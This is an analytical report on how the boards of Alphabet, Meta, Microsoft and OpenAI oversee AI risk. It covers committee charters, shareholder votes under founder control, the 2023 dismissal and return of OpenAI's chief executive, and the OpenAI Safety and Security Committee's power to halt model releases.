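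Meta also reviews products for risk before launch. *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) describes a programme in which AI helps staff find privacy, safety and security problems during development. Michel Protti is Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, so a problem with a new model is likely to surface there. But the committee's charter requires reports on the reviews' findings only where they bear on privacy. Meta says the committee's quarterly briefings cover the global policy landscape, the privacy programme and the outside assessment, among other things.

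Meta's employees have a slightly better way to raise concerns with the board than Alphabet's do, because Meta's committee oversees a process for anonymous complaints that covers breaches of the employee code of conduct as well as accounting. An engineer who believed that colleagues had rigged a safety test could use this process if the rigging broke the code.

### Whether either committee could stop a model

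Meta's charter gives the Audit & Privacy Committee no power to halt a release, and Microsoft's description of its public policy committee doesn't suggest one either. To stop a release, each committee would have to persuade management or go to the full board.

If Killefer learned that a Meta model could break into widely used software and was days from release, her committee could question managers and hire an outside expert, then take the matter to Kimmitt. As lead independent director, he can call a special board meeting and put an item on its agenda without Zuckerberg's agreement. Eleven of the twelve directors are independent, so they could outvote Zuckerberg on a delay, though his shares would let him replace them afterwards. All of this would be possible even if the charter didn't mention "generative AI", but the mention helps the news reach the committee because whoever has it knows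 that the committee is supposed to hear it.

There appears to be no public record of either committee delaying, altering or stopping a model. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because neither company publishes its committees' minutes and managers may change a launch after a director asks about it. Outsiders know of the delays that OpenAI's committee requested because its chair testified about them in court. Shareholders cannot tell whether a committee improves models or only listens to a presentation four times a year.

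The closest thing to a public test of the Microsoft committee's oversight came in 2025, when the company cut off some military use of its cloud and AI services after journalists reported that the services had supported mass surveillance of Palestinians. An earlier company review had found no breach of Microsoft's terms. The committee's charter already included responsible AI, and its wording seems meant to catch this sort of harm, but it took press reports to bring about the change. The directors may have pressed for it in private once the story was out.

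Some shareholders remain dissatisfied even though Microsoft already has a committee with AI in its charter, and they want evidence that the company's checks work. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) supports a proposal for the December 8 meeting that would have Microsoft report on how well it detects such misuse by customers. A similar proposal won over 26% support in 2025.

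### How many companies name a committee

*US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026), from the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, examined the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, an index of about a hundred very large US companies. Of these companies, 54% disclosed that the board or one of its committees oversaw AI. Of those that did, 63% gave the job to a specific committee, most often an audit or technology committee, and 37% left it with the full board.

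About 34% of S&P 100 companies disclosed committee oversight of AI, about 20% relied on the full board, and the remaining 46% disclosed no board oversight of AI. SHARE mistakenly quoted the 63% as a share of the whole index, which makes committee oversight look like the norm. Alphabet is therefore less unusual than SHARE's letter suggests, but most companies in the index do not build frontier models, so matching them is a weak defence.

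Wenger reports that 49% of US investors thought board oversight of AI should be "codified in a committee charter or relevant governing documents", but the figure comes from Glass Lewis's 2024 policy survey. Investors' views may have changed since then, given how much more capable the models have become. In the same survey, 65% wanted all companies to disclose clearly how their boards oversee AI, so investors seem to care somewhat more about being told who is responsible than about which document it is written in.

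Disclosure is rare among smaller companies. *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026), from the proxy adviser ISS, found that 245 of 3,048 companies (8%) disclosed board oversight of AI. In Europe, around seven in ten large companies now have it, according to Glass Lewis's *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026).

Boards sometimes make a committee responsible for AI without saying so in its charter. EY (2025) found that in the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, audit committees with responsibility for AI were less likely than other committees to have it in writing. Meta's audit committee is an exception because its charter names AI. SHARE argues that charter language would give Alphabet's shareholders a durable system of oversight, but Meta's board replaced its own language with a narrower version after about a year. Both versions were public, so anyone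 could compare them and see what Meta had dropped.

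## Shareholder votes and founder control at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

Knowing which directors are responsible for AI helps shareholders only if they can vote those directors out. Microsoft's shareholders can do so by an ordinary majority. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold most of the votes, so they can keep a director who neglects AI risk or remove one they find too strict, even if every other shareholder disagrees.

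### Who holds the votes

On April 6, 2026, the record date for its June meeting, Alphabet had 5.82 billion Class A shares, 836 million ten-vote Class B shares and 5.46 billion non-voting Class C shares. Class B makes up 6.9% of the shares but 58.9% of the votes. Larry Page holds 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, nearly all of it through Class B. Together they have a majority, but neither has one alone, so if they disagreed about a director, the other shareholders' votes would decide the outcome. BlackRock, the largest outside holder that Alphabet lists, has 2.5% of the votes.

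The founders' position is also stable. Alphabet pays its employees in Class C stock, at a cost of about $25 billion in 2025. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by the filings-data provider SEC-API, points out that this dilutes everyone's ownership without changing anyone's share of the votes. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) gives slightly different share counts for July 15, which would leave the founders with 52.6% of the votes if they had sold nothing since April.

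Mark Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes at Meta because he owns nearly all of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal, puts his holding at roughly 13% of the stock, which is consistent with that voting share. If ten-vote shares make up a fraction e of a company's stock and the rest carry one vote each, holders of the ten-vote shares have 10e / (10e + 1 − e) of the votes. When e is 13.5%, they have 61%. They have a majority whenever e is above one eleventh, or about 9.1%.

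At Microsoft, where every share has one vote, voting power matches ownership.

### How to read a losing vote

Neither Alphabet nor Meta publishes results by share class, so the official percentage hides what the other shareholders wanted. It is possible to estimate this, though. Suppose the founders hold a fraction f of the votes and use all of them against a proposal, which receives a fraction x overall. Every vote in favour must then have come from the remaining 1 − f, so:

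outside support = x / (1 − f)

If a founder holds 51% of the votes and opposes a proposal that receives 15% of the total, the proposal seems to have failed badly, but it won 0.15 / 0.49, or about 31%, of the outside votes. If all the outside shareholders had backed it, it would have received 49% and still lost.

The formula assumes that f is the founders' share of the votes cast. This equals their share of all existing votes only if other shareholders vote at the same rate as the founders, and they usually don't. At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, 12.37 billion of a possible 14.18 billion votes counted towards the shareholder proposals. If Page and Brin voted all their shares, they had 60.5% of the votes counted, compared with 52.7% of all votes, and only about 73% of the other votes were cast. If other shareholders kept voting at that rate, the founders could defeat any proposal with about 42%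 of all votes.

### Proposal 12

The proposal to add AI to Alphabet's Audit Committee charter was item 12 of 14 on the June 5, 2026 ballot. SHARE filed it for the Pension Plan of the United Church of Canada. The co-filers included the fund manager Parnassus Investments and the Danish pension company PFA Pension, according to a SHARE press release (2026).

The proposal asked Alphabet's board to give the committee formal oversight of responsible AI development and deployment, and of AI risks to the human rights of users and others. The committee would review whatever it considered significant in Alphabet's AI strategy, AI regulation and how the company carried out its own AI policies, and discuss it with the full board. The proposal did not ask for the committee to have the power to halt releases. It was also non-binding, so the board could have ignored it even if it had passed.

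SHARE first pointed to Alphabet's capital spending, mostly on technical infrastructure, which rose from $52.5 billion in 2024 to $91.4 billion in 2025. The company warns in its annual report that its AI tools could harm human rights, privacy and employment. SHARE then listed what weak oversight had already cost. Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle claims that Google Assistant had recorded private conversations, and Alphabet committed $500 million over ten years to settle the antitrust lawsuit that produced the RCC.

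These cases show that oversight failures can be expensive, but they concern privacy and competition, and the RCC already covers that kind of legal risk. SHARE made a better argument that without charter language, shareholders have no assurance that anyone on the board systematically monitors AI risk, or that there is a defined way to bring AI problems to the directors. The board had removed its human rights wording the previous October, which made this argument harder to dismiss. SHARE could also cite guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, which recommends board committees for AI risk, and Accenture, whose audit committee discusses AI under its charter.

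However, the requested wording alone would not have created such a route, because it let the committee decide what was significant and did not set a test result that would trigger a report or a deadline for reporting. It would also have given the job to the same three directors who make up the RCC.

The board argued that broad charters keep its committees "nimble and flexible", and pointed to Alphabet's annual report on responsible AI and to its model cards, which describe individual models and their test results. SHARE correctly answered that these documents cover operations, not board oversight. A model card can show what a test found, but not whether any director saw the result before launch. The flexibility argument is not very strong either, since a charter can name AI and still let the committee take up anything else.

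*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* reports, from Alphabet's June 11 filing, that Proposal 12 received 461 million votes for and 11.86 billion against, or 3.73% support. Excluding the founders' votes raises support to about 9.4%. SEC-API excludes all Class B votes, assuming they were all cast against the proposal, and gets 11.5%.

Founder control did not defeat Proposal 12, which would have lost badly even under one share, one vote. Around nine in ten outside votes failed to support it. The low support is surprising because about half of US investors in the Glass Lewis survey wanted AI oversight written into a charter or similar document. Investors who like the idea in general may be reluctant to impose it on a particular board. Some may also have wanted to give the RCC time, or thought that an audit committee that meets thirteen times a year already had enough work.

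Alphabet created the RCC in October 2025 and then cited it in reply to the proposal. SEC-API suggests on this basis that the proposal prompted the company to act before the vote, but the RCC seems to have come first, since the proposal includes criticism of the October charters.

The low result also makes the proposal harder to resubmit. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's thresholds, a proposal generally needs 5% of the vote the first time for shareholders to count on being able to bring it back. The founders' votes count toward the total, so a proposal at Alphabet needs roughly 12.7% of outside votes to reach 5%. Alphabet can probably keep a similar proposal off its next ballot.

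### The other votes on AI and on control

Several other proposals at the same meeting won much more support from outside shareholders. In this table, the middle column of figures is calculated by applying the formula above to the founders' 60.5% of the votes counted, and the last column is SEC-API's estimate.

| Proposal at Alphabet, June 2026 | Official support | Without the founders' votes | Without any Class B votes |
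|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 31.10% | 79% | 96% |
| Report on the data used to train and run AI | 12.21% | 31% | 38% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% | 23% | 29% |
| Report on data privacy governance | 6.01% | 15% | 19% |
| AI in the Audit Committee charter (Proposal 12) | 3.73% | 9% | 12% |
| Report on water use and AI | 1.50% | 4% | 5% |

The two estimates differ because some Class B shares belong to people other than Page and Brin, such as the director John Doerr, and nobody outside Alphabet knows how those holders voted. For the equal-voting proposal, the higher figure is probably close to what Class A shareholders wanted, because about 8.5 billion votes went against it and Class B shares alone carry 8.36 billion.

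NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan and Mercy Investment Services filed that proposal. It asked the board to move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years, the limit that the Council of Institutional Investors recommends for unequal voting rights. Alphabet's outside shareholders are therefore close to unanimous about wanting more power over the board, but few of them supported changing a committee's charter. That priority is reasonable, because equal voting would give them influence over every subject, including AI.

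The two AI proposals that received the most support asked Alphabet for information. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, wanted a report on the risks of improperly obtained data, and Vancity Investment Management wanted an outside assessment of how Alphabet could reduce AI falsehoods. Outside shareholders were two to three times as likely to support these proposals as Proposal 12, which fits the preference for disclosure in the Glass Lewis survey.

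Large investors can also press Alphabet without winning a vote. The day before the meeting, Nolan (2026) reported in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that a coalition managing $1.15 trillion wanted the company to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. Alphabet doesn't have to answer, though it may well do so for investors of that size.

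Meta's shareholders also rejected every outside proposal at their May 2026 meeting, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms Investors Reject Proposals as Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI* (2026). Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) lists one proposal for a report on the risks of Meta's use of data for AI and another for one vote per share. A third asked Meta to publish vote results by share class, which would have made estimates of outside support unnecessary.

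Dissent at Meta can still be considerable. In *Meta SEC Filing* (2026), the sponsor of a 2025 human rights proposal calculated that the proposal won more than 46% of the votes, excluding Zuckerberg's. If Zuckerberg cast 61% of the total, 46% support among other shareholders would appear as about 18% in the official count. The official figure would be lower if those shareholders voted at a lower rate than he did.

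Microsoft's vote totals need no such correction. The 26% support for the 2025 proposal on customers' misuse of its technology roughly reflects the views of its shareholders as a whole. The Alphabet proposal on AI data had slightly more support from outside shareholders, about 31%, but officially received 12%. The two proposals asked for different things, so the comparison is rough. Still, Microsoft's directors have to consider what happens if 26% becomes 51%, because the same shareholders elect them, whereas Alphabet's directors can keep their seats even if outside support climbs to 96%.

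### What founder control does to directors

Alphabet defends its share structure by saying that it "insulates us from short-term pressures" and lets the company make large, long-term investments such as its early work in AI. The same protection could help a cautious board. If a board delayed a model by six weeks and a competitor released a similar one first, the company's share price might fall. At Microsoft, an activist investor could respond by running rival candidates for the board. At Alphabet, such a campaign would fail if Page and Brin supported the delay, so the other directors would need to persuade only these two shareholders, who both sit on the board and understand the technology.

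The founders' voting control protects directors from other shareholders only while the founders agree with those directors. There is no public record of Larry Page and Sergey Brin removing anyone at Alphabet over AI safety, but directors who know the founders have the votes to remove them may never oppose them.

The elections at the June meeting show how little outside shareholders' opinions count. John Hennessy, the independent chair of Alphabet's board, won re-election with 85% of the vote, but SEC-API estimates the figure at 54% without Class B shares. If Hennessy had not won a majority, Alphabet's rules would have required Hennessy to offer to resign, and the Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee, which Hennessy chairs, would have reviewed the offer. Roger Ferguson, who chairs both the RCC and the Audit Committee, received 98.5%, so few investors seem to hold Ferguson responsible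 for any weakness in AI oversight.

The founders' votes have overridden the other shareholders before. According to the sponsors of the equal-voting proposal, the insiders' ten-vote shares were the main reason the company could create the non-voting Class C stock against the other shareholders' wishes. That decision was about keeping control, so it is only weak evidence of how the founders would vote in a dispute about a dangerous model.

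A company can also protect directors from the market without making them depend on its founders for their seats. Anthropic has tried to do this through its trust, although its founders also have a special voting share. Alphabet and Meta have no equivalent, so the quality of their oversight depends heavily on what two people at Alphabet and one at Meta think about AI risk.

Alphabet's independent directors are better placed than Meta's to overrule their chief executive. Sundar Pichai holds 227,560 Class A shares, less than 0.002% of the votes, and could not prevent his dismissal if the founders accepted it. Meta's directors would have to overrule Mark Zuckerberg, who as controlling shareholder decides whether they stay on the board.

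## The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI had a board that no shareholder could vote out, unlike the boards of Alphabet and Meta. On November 17 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days he was set to return, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. Much of what is publicly known about those days comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused Altman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose. Former directors and executives gave sworn evidence in the case in 2025 and 2026.

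### A nonprofit in charge of a capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Donations did not cover the computing it needed, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take outside investment. The subsidiary capped investors' profits at 100 times their investment, according to *Non-profit motives*, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. The cap was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before that point.

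Microsoft invested $13 billion in total, and a January 2023 memo to its board projected a return of $92 billion, GeekWire reported from the trial. But Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board and no vote on who sat there. The nonprofit had full management control of the subsidiary, according to Not For Private Gain. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and they owed no comparable duty to investors.

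The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These three held no equity in OpenAI, according to OpenAI (2023).

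Any four of the six directors could dismiss the chief executive, remove another director or stop a product. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody outside the board could vote to reverse such a decision. Altman had said in the spring of 2023 that the board could fire him. He recalled the remark at Davos in January 2024 and added, "The board did that" (Fortune, 2024).

### Why the directors lost trust in Altman

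Toner testified that Altman did not give the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* gives examples that bear more directly on safety. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. The directors were surprised to find that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund, though he said he did not benefit from it.

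The directors' doubts about Altman's honesty affected everything else they were supposed to oversee. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," McCauley testified, according to Piedmont Exedra.

Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he says he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors left during 2023, which gave him that majority. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were only half of the remaining board, so they needed his vote.

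At the request of the three independent directors, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it to them as a disappearing email. He withheld it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make" the discussions about his conduct "disappear".

The memo's evidence was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the others involved. In one section, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's view of the safety review for a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever never asked the colleague, and in 2025 he conceded that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. Toner testified that it had not, and that Altman had told the board the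 model did not need the review.

### November 16 to 22

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026).

The directors told Altman by video call on Friday that he was being removed, then published a short statement. It said that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work, but it gave no examples. The directors also removed Brockman from the board. They expected him to stay on as an employee, but he left with Altman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning, and testified that he never got a clear explanation from the directors. He called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI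 ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI* reports that by Saturday, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers preparing a new company to house Altman's team. Sutskever testified that OpenAI's directors held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

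OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would go against its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible reading of the nonprofit's duties, because a charity set up to make AGI safe might have to sacrifice its own subsidiary. But it gave 770 employees little reason to side with the board.

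On Sunday the board said it stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Murati had been texting Altman about how to get him back. According to the texts, she had rehired him, but this evidently had no effect.

On Monday, November 20, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Murati signed first. About 738 of roughly 770 employees had signed by 5:10 pm Eastern time, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, and 747, or 97%, had signed by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023), but nobody seems to have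 seriously disputed the scale of the revolt.

Sutskever also signed, but D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still had legal control as three of the four remaining board members. They held out through Monday night. Shear, whom they had chosen as chief executive, then threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

The directors agreed on Tuesday, November 21, to take Altman back (Gordon, 2023). Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, along with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman did not get his board seat back at first, and Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer. At the trial, Altman said he had made the old board's departure a condition of his return and had wanted a new board that "would work with me" (Piedmont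 Exedra).

Microsoft's influence over the new board is still disputed. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella objected to two of them, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella says OpenAI was free to ignore these suggestions. Legally, it was, but OpenAI had good reason to listen because it had nearly lost its whole staff to Microsoft.

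### What the law firm found

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the report itself.

WilmerHale found that the old board acted within its "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It concluded that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They had acted quickly, without holding a full inquiry, warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond.

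The firm also found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. This is the finding most at odds with the directors' later testimony, in which Toner and McCauley listed resistance to oversight among their reasons and Toner complained specifically about missing safety information. The accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because the directors objected that they could not rely on what Altman told them, including about safety reviews, and none has said that a particular model was too dangerous to release.

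WilmerHale criticised both sides, which makes its conclusions somewhat more credible. But Taylor and Summers, who commissioned the review, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Outsiders also cannot check the summary against the evidence. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence, though he was too far removed from the investigation to judge its quality.

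After receiving the findings, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and reinstated him as a director. It also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. This might have helped the previous directors, who had relied on two executives for most of their evidence.

Altman still denies the central accusation. He testified that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all testified otherwise. Their agreement is significant evidence, although Sutskever's memo relied so heavily on Murati that the two are not fully independent witnesses. The jury found for OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims concerned the use of a charity's assets, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the board.

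### Why the dismissal did not last

The simplest explanation is that the directors prepared badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo suggested people the directors might want to interview, but he knew of no attempt to do so. He had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". The directors also appointed Murati interim chief executive without making sure she would defend the removal. Toner testified that Murati's concerns had been a significant factor in the decision, yet Murati never told her staff so. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which side would win and did not realise that her support could decide the outcome.

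Some of this secrecy was reasonable. If the directors had interviewed a dozen employees, Altman would probably have heard about it, and one changed vote would have left them without a majority. But that reason no longer applied once they had dismissed him. They could have published examples on Friday evening, or at least shown them to Nadella and Shear. They may have had legal reasons for keeping quiet. Either way, employees knew Altman but had no details of the accusation against him when they had to decide whether to support him.

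Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. This gave them a strong reason to want Altman back quickly, but it is hard to say how many signed the letter because of it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety. Sutskever said he was not worried about losing his own equity. He explained that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

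Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others over. Divided among all 770 employees, that would have been about $38 million each. Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman, and he may not have needed to. Because OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers and Microsoft had rights to the technology, the staff could have continued much the same work at Microsoft without a nonprofit board overseeing them.

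This was probably the directors' biggest problem, because it meant they could not use their authority to make AI development safer or slower. If they had held out, they would have kept control of a nearly empty company while the same people built the same models elsewhere. Better preparation might have won over some employees and perhaps Nadella, but it would not have given OpenAI its own computers.

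Altman allegedly withheld information from the board, which helps to explain both why the directors removed him and why the removal went so badly. Directors who usually learn about products from social media will struggle to build a case against the chief executive, and they will know few of the employees whose support they need. But better information about the models would not have been enough, since Sutskever saw the staff every day and still misjudged them.

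### The powers the board had, and Alphabet's position

Of the five powers that directors need, OpenAI's board clearly had two: a mandate to put the mission first and the authority to dismiss the chief executive. Of the others, it most obviously lacked information, as it did not always know that a model was about to be released. It could have voted to halt a model, but no rule required its approval before a release. The Safety and Security Committee, with its power to halt releases, was created later.

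Nobody could remove OpenAI's directors, but three of them gave up their seats because the company seemed likely to collapse if they stayed. A legal right to stay in office protects directors from being voted out, but it gives them little protection when employees can all leave at once.

Alphabet's seven independent directors would face a weaker version of some of these pressures. If they dismissed Sundar Pichai over a dangerous model, no outside supplier could offer his staff the same computers, because Google runs its own data centres. Its employees own shares that trade every day, so a crisis would lower the share price but would not cancel their only chance to sell. Researchers at Google DeepMind could still leave for a competitor. During OpenAI's crisis, Murati urged Nadella to help stop researchers from going to "Demis or Elon" (Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk). In a dispute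 at Google, competitors would be recruiting DeepMind's researchers instead.

Alphabet's directors are also better equipped than OpenAI's were to prepare a case for removing a chief executive. Most have long experience of running large institutions, and the Risk and Compliance Committee can question any employee and see any record. The directors could conduct the full inquiry that WilmerHale faulted OpenAI's directors for skipping, though Pichai would probably hear of it.

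But Alphabet's directors are much easier to remove than OpenAI's were. Altman's supporters needed a staff revolt and an offer of billions of dollars to get three directors to resign. Larry Page and Sergey Brin could replace all seven of Alphabet's independent directors with their own votes. If the founders agreed that Pichai should go, his dismissal would probably last, because no other shareholder could reverse it. The directors would therefore be wise to consult the founders first, and would probably drop the attempt to dismiss him if the founders wanted the model released.

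## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its power to halt a release

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) six months after its directors dismissed Sam Altman. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and it can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety standards. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have no committee with a comparable power. OpenAI has promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep this arrangement, so its directors can't simply replace it the way Meta's directors replaced their committee's charter.

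### How the committee got its power

OpenAI announced the SSC in May 2024 and put Altman and three other directors on it. Its first job was a 90-day review of the company's safety practices. In *California's Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status and Valuation*, the consumer group Public Citizen complained that OpenAI's safety leaders had left and that a group headed by Altman, apparently the SSC, had replaced the safety team. It is hard for a committee to oversee a chief executive who sits on it. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became the chair.

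The nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in a resolution dated September 15, 2024. OpenAI had not published it two years later, so outsiders know its contents mainly from one sentence that the attorneys general quoted.

The committee nearly lost its authority over models soon afterwards. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business, while the nonprofit did charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The nonprofit would have kept only a minority shareholder's influence.

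State attorneys general supervise charities, so they could object to OpenAI's plan to sideline its nonprofit. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". OpenAI dropped the plan after pressure from Delaware's Kathy Jennings and California's Rob Bonta. In a letter to Bonta's office, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit controlled the business and would continue to do so.

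The final deal, which closed on October 28, 2025, left the nonprofit with less control than that letter implies. The table follows the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | Before the restructuring | Proposal of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
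| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the whole business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Choice of directors; safety and security decisions |
| Who governs AGI? | The nonprofit | Not mentioned | The company, subject to the nonprofit's powers above |

The old board could in principle overrule managers on anything, including prices and lobbying, whereas the new one must either show that a decision concerns safety or security or replace the company's directors. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the restructuring, called the surviving protections "modest but meaningful", which is a fair description of the documents.

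### The California memorandum, clause by clause

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains OpenAI's commitments to California. A few of its 28 clauses give the nonprofit most of its authority over models.

Clause 2 gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, through a special class of stock called Class N. Only the Foundation can decide to give up that stock. Its board can also remove the company's directors. Shareholders can do so too by a two-thirds vote, but they can remove no more than a third of the directors in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the shares after the deal. If every share carries one vote, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares (0.667 / 0.74) to remove a director the Foundation supported. The Foundation could block them with the support of one sizeable ally,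 such as Microsoft. Even if shareholders removed a director for being too cautious, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

Under the mission-only rule in Clause 8, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance these interests against others. The rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation and binds the board as well as the SSC. If a six-week safety delay would lose OpenAI a large customer, the directors have to ignore the loss.

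OpenAI's leaders have long argued that the mission requires OpenAI to stay at the frontier, so a determined director could get around this rule by saying that losing customers to a less careful competitor would be bad for humanity. That argument might be correct. The rule stops directors from citing profit openly, which has some value if a court or an attorney general later reads the minutes, but it doesn't settle how much a delay would help or hurt the mission.

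Under clause 9, the SSC stays with the nonprofit and keeps its 2024 powers, including oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment". The company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions relating to safety and security, consistent with earlier practice. An approval right is stronger than a power to halt because a model that needs approval cannot be released until the directors finish their review, whereas a committee that can only halt a release has to act before the launch date. OpenAI must give the contract to California's attorney general but does not have to publish it, and it has not disclosed what the contract covers.

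Clause 10 keeps the committee's chair off the company's board. The chair may observe all meetings of that board and its committees, and receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. This should prevent a repeat of 2022, when Helen Toner, then a director, learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, but it does not help Kolter if managers tell neither board about a problem. On paper, Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee has a stronger right to information, since it can summon any employee and inspect any record.

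Clause 11 lets the SSC require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a model's release, even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee therefore does not have to prove that the company broke its own rules. This matters because companies set such thresholds in advance, in documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and a model can turn out to be dangerous in a way those documents do not cover. It is less clear whether the SSC can stop a test or a training run. Clause 9 mentions development, and pausing a test seems milder than halting a release, but a company lawyer could argue that the power covers only releases.

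Clause 13 requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and services it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC's members could use this clause to obtain a team of engineers to examine models for them. If they have no such team, it is probably because the Foundation's board has not insisted on one.

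Finally, in a small concession, clause 14 gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only on the nonprofit Foundation's board. At the time, the committee's chair, Kolter, was the only Foundation director who was not also on the company's board.

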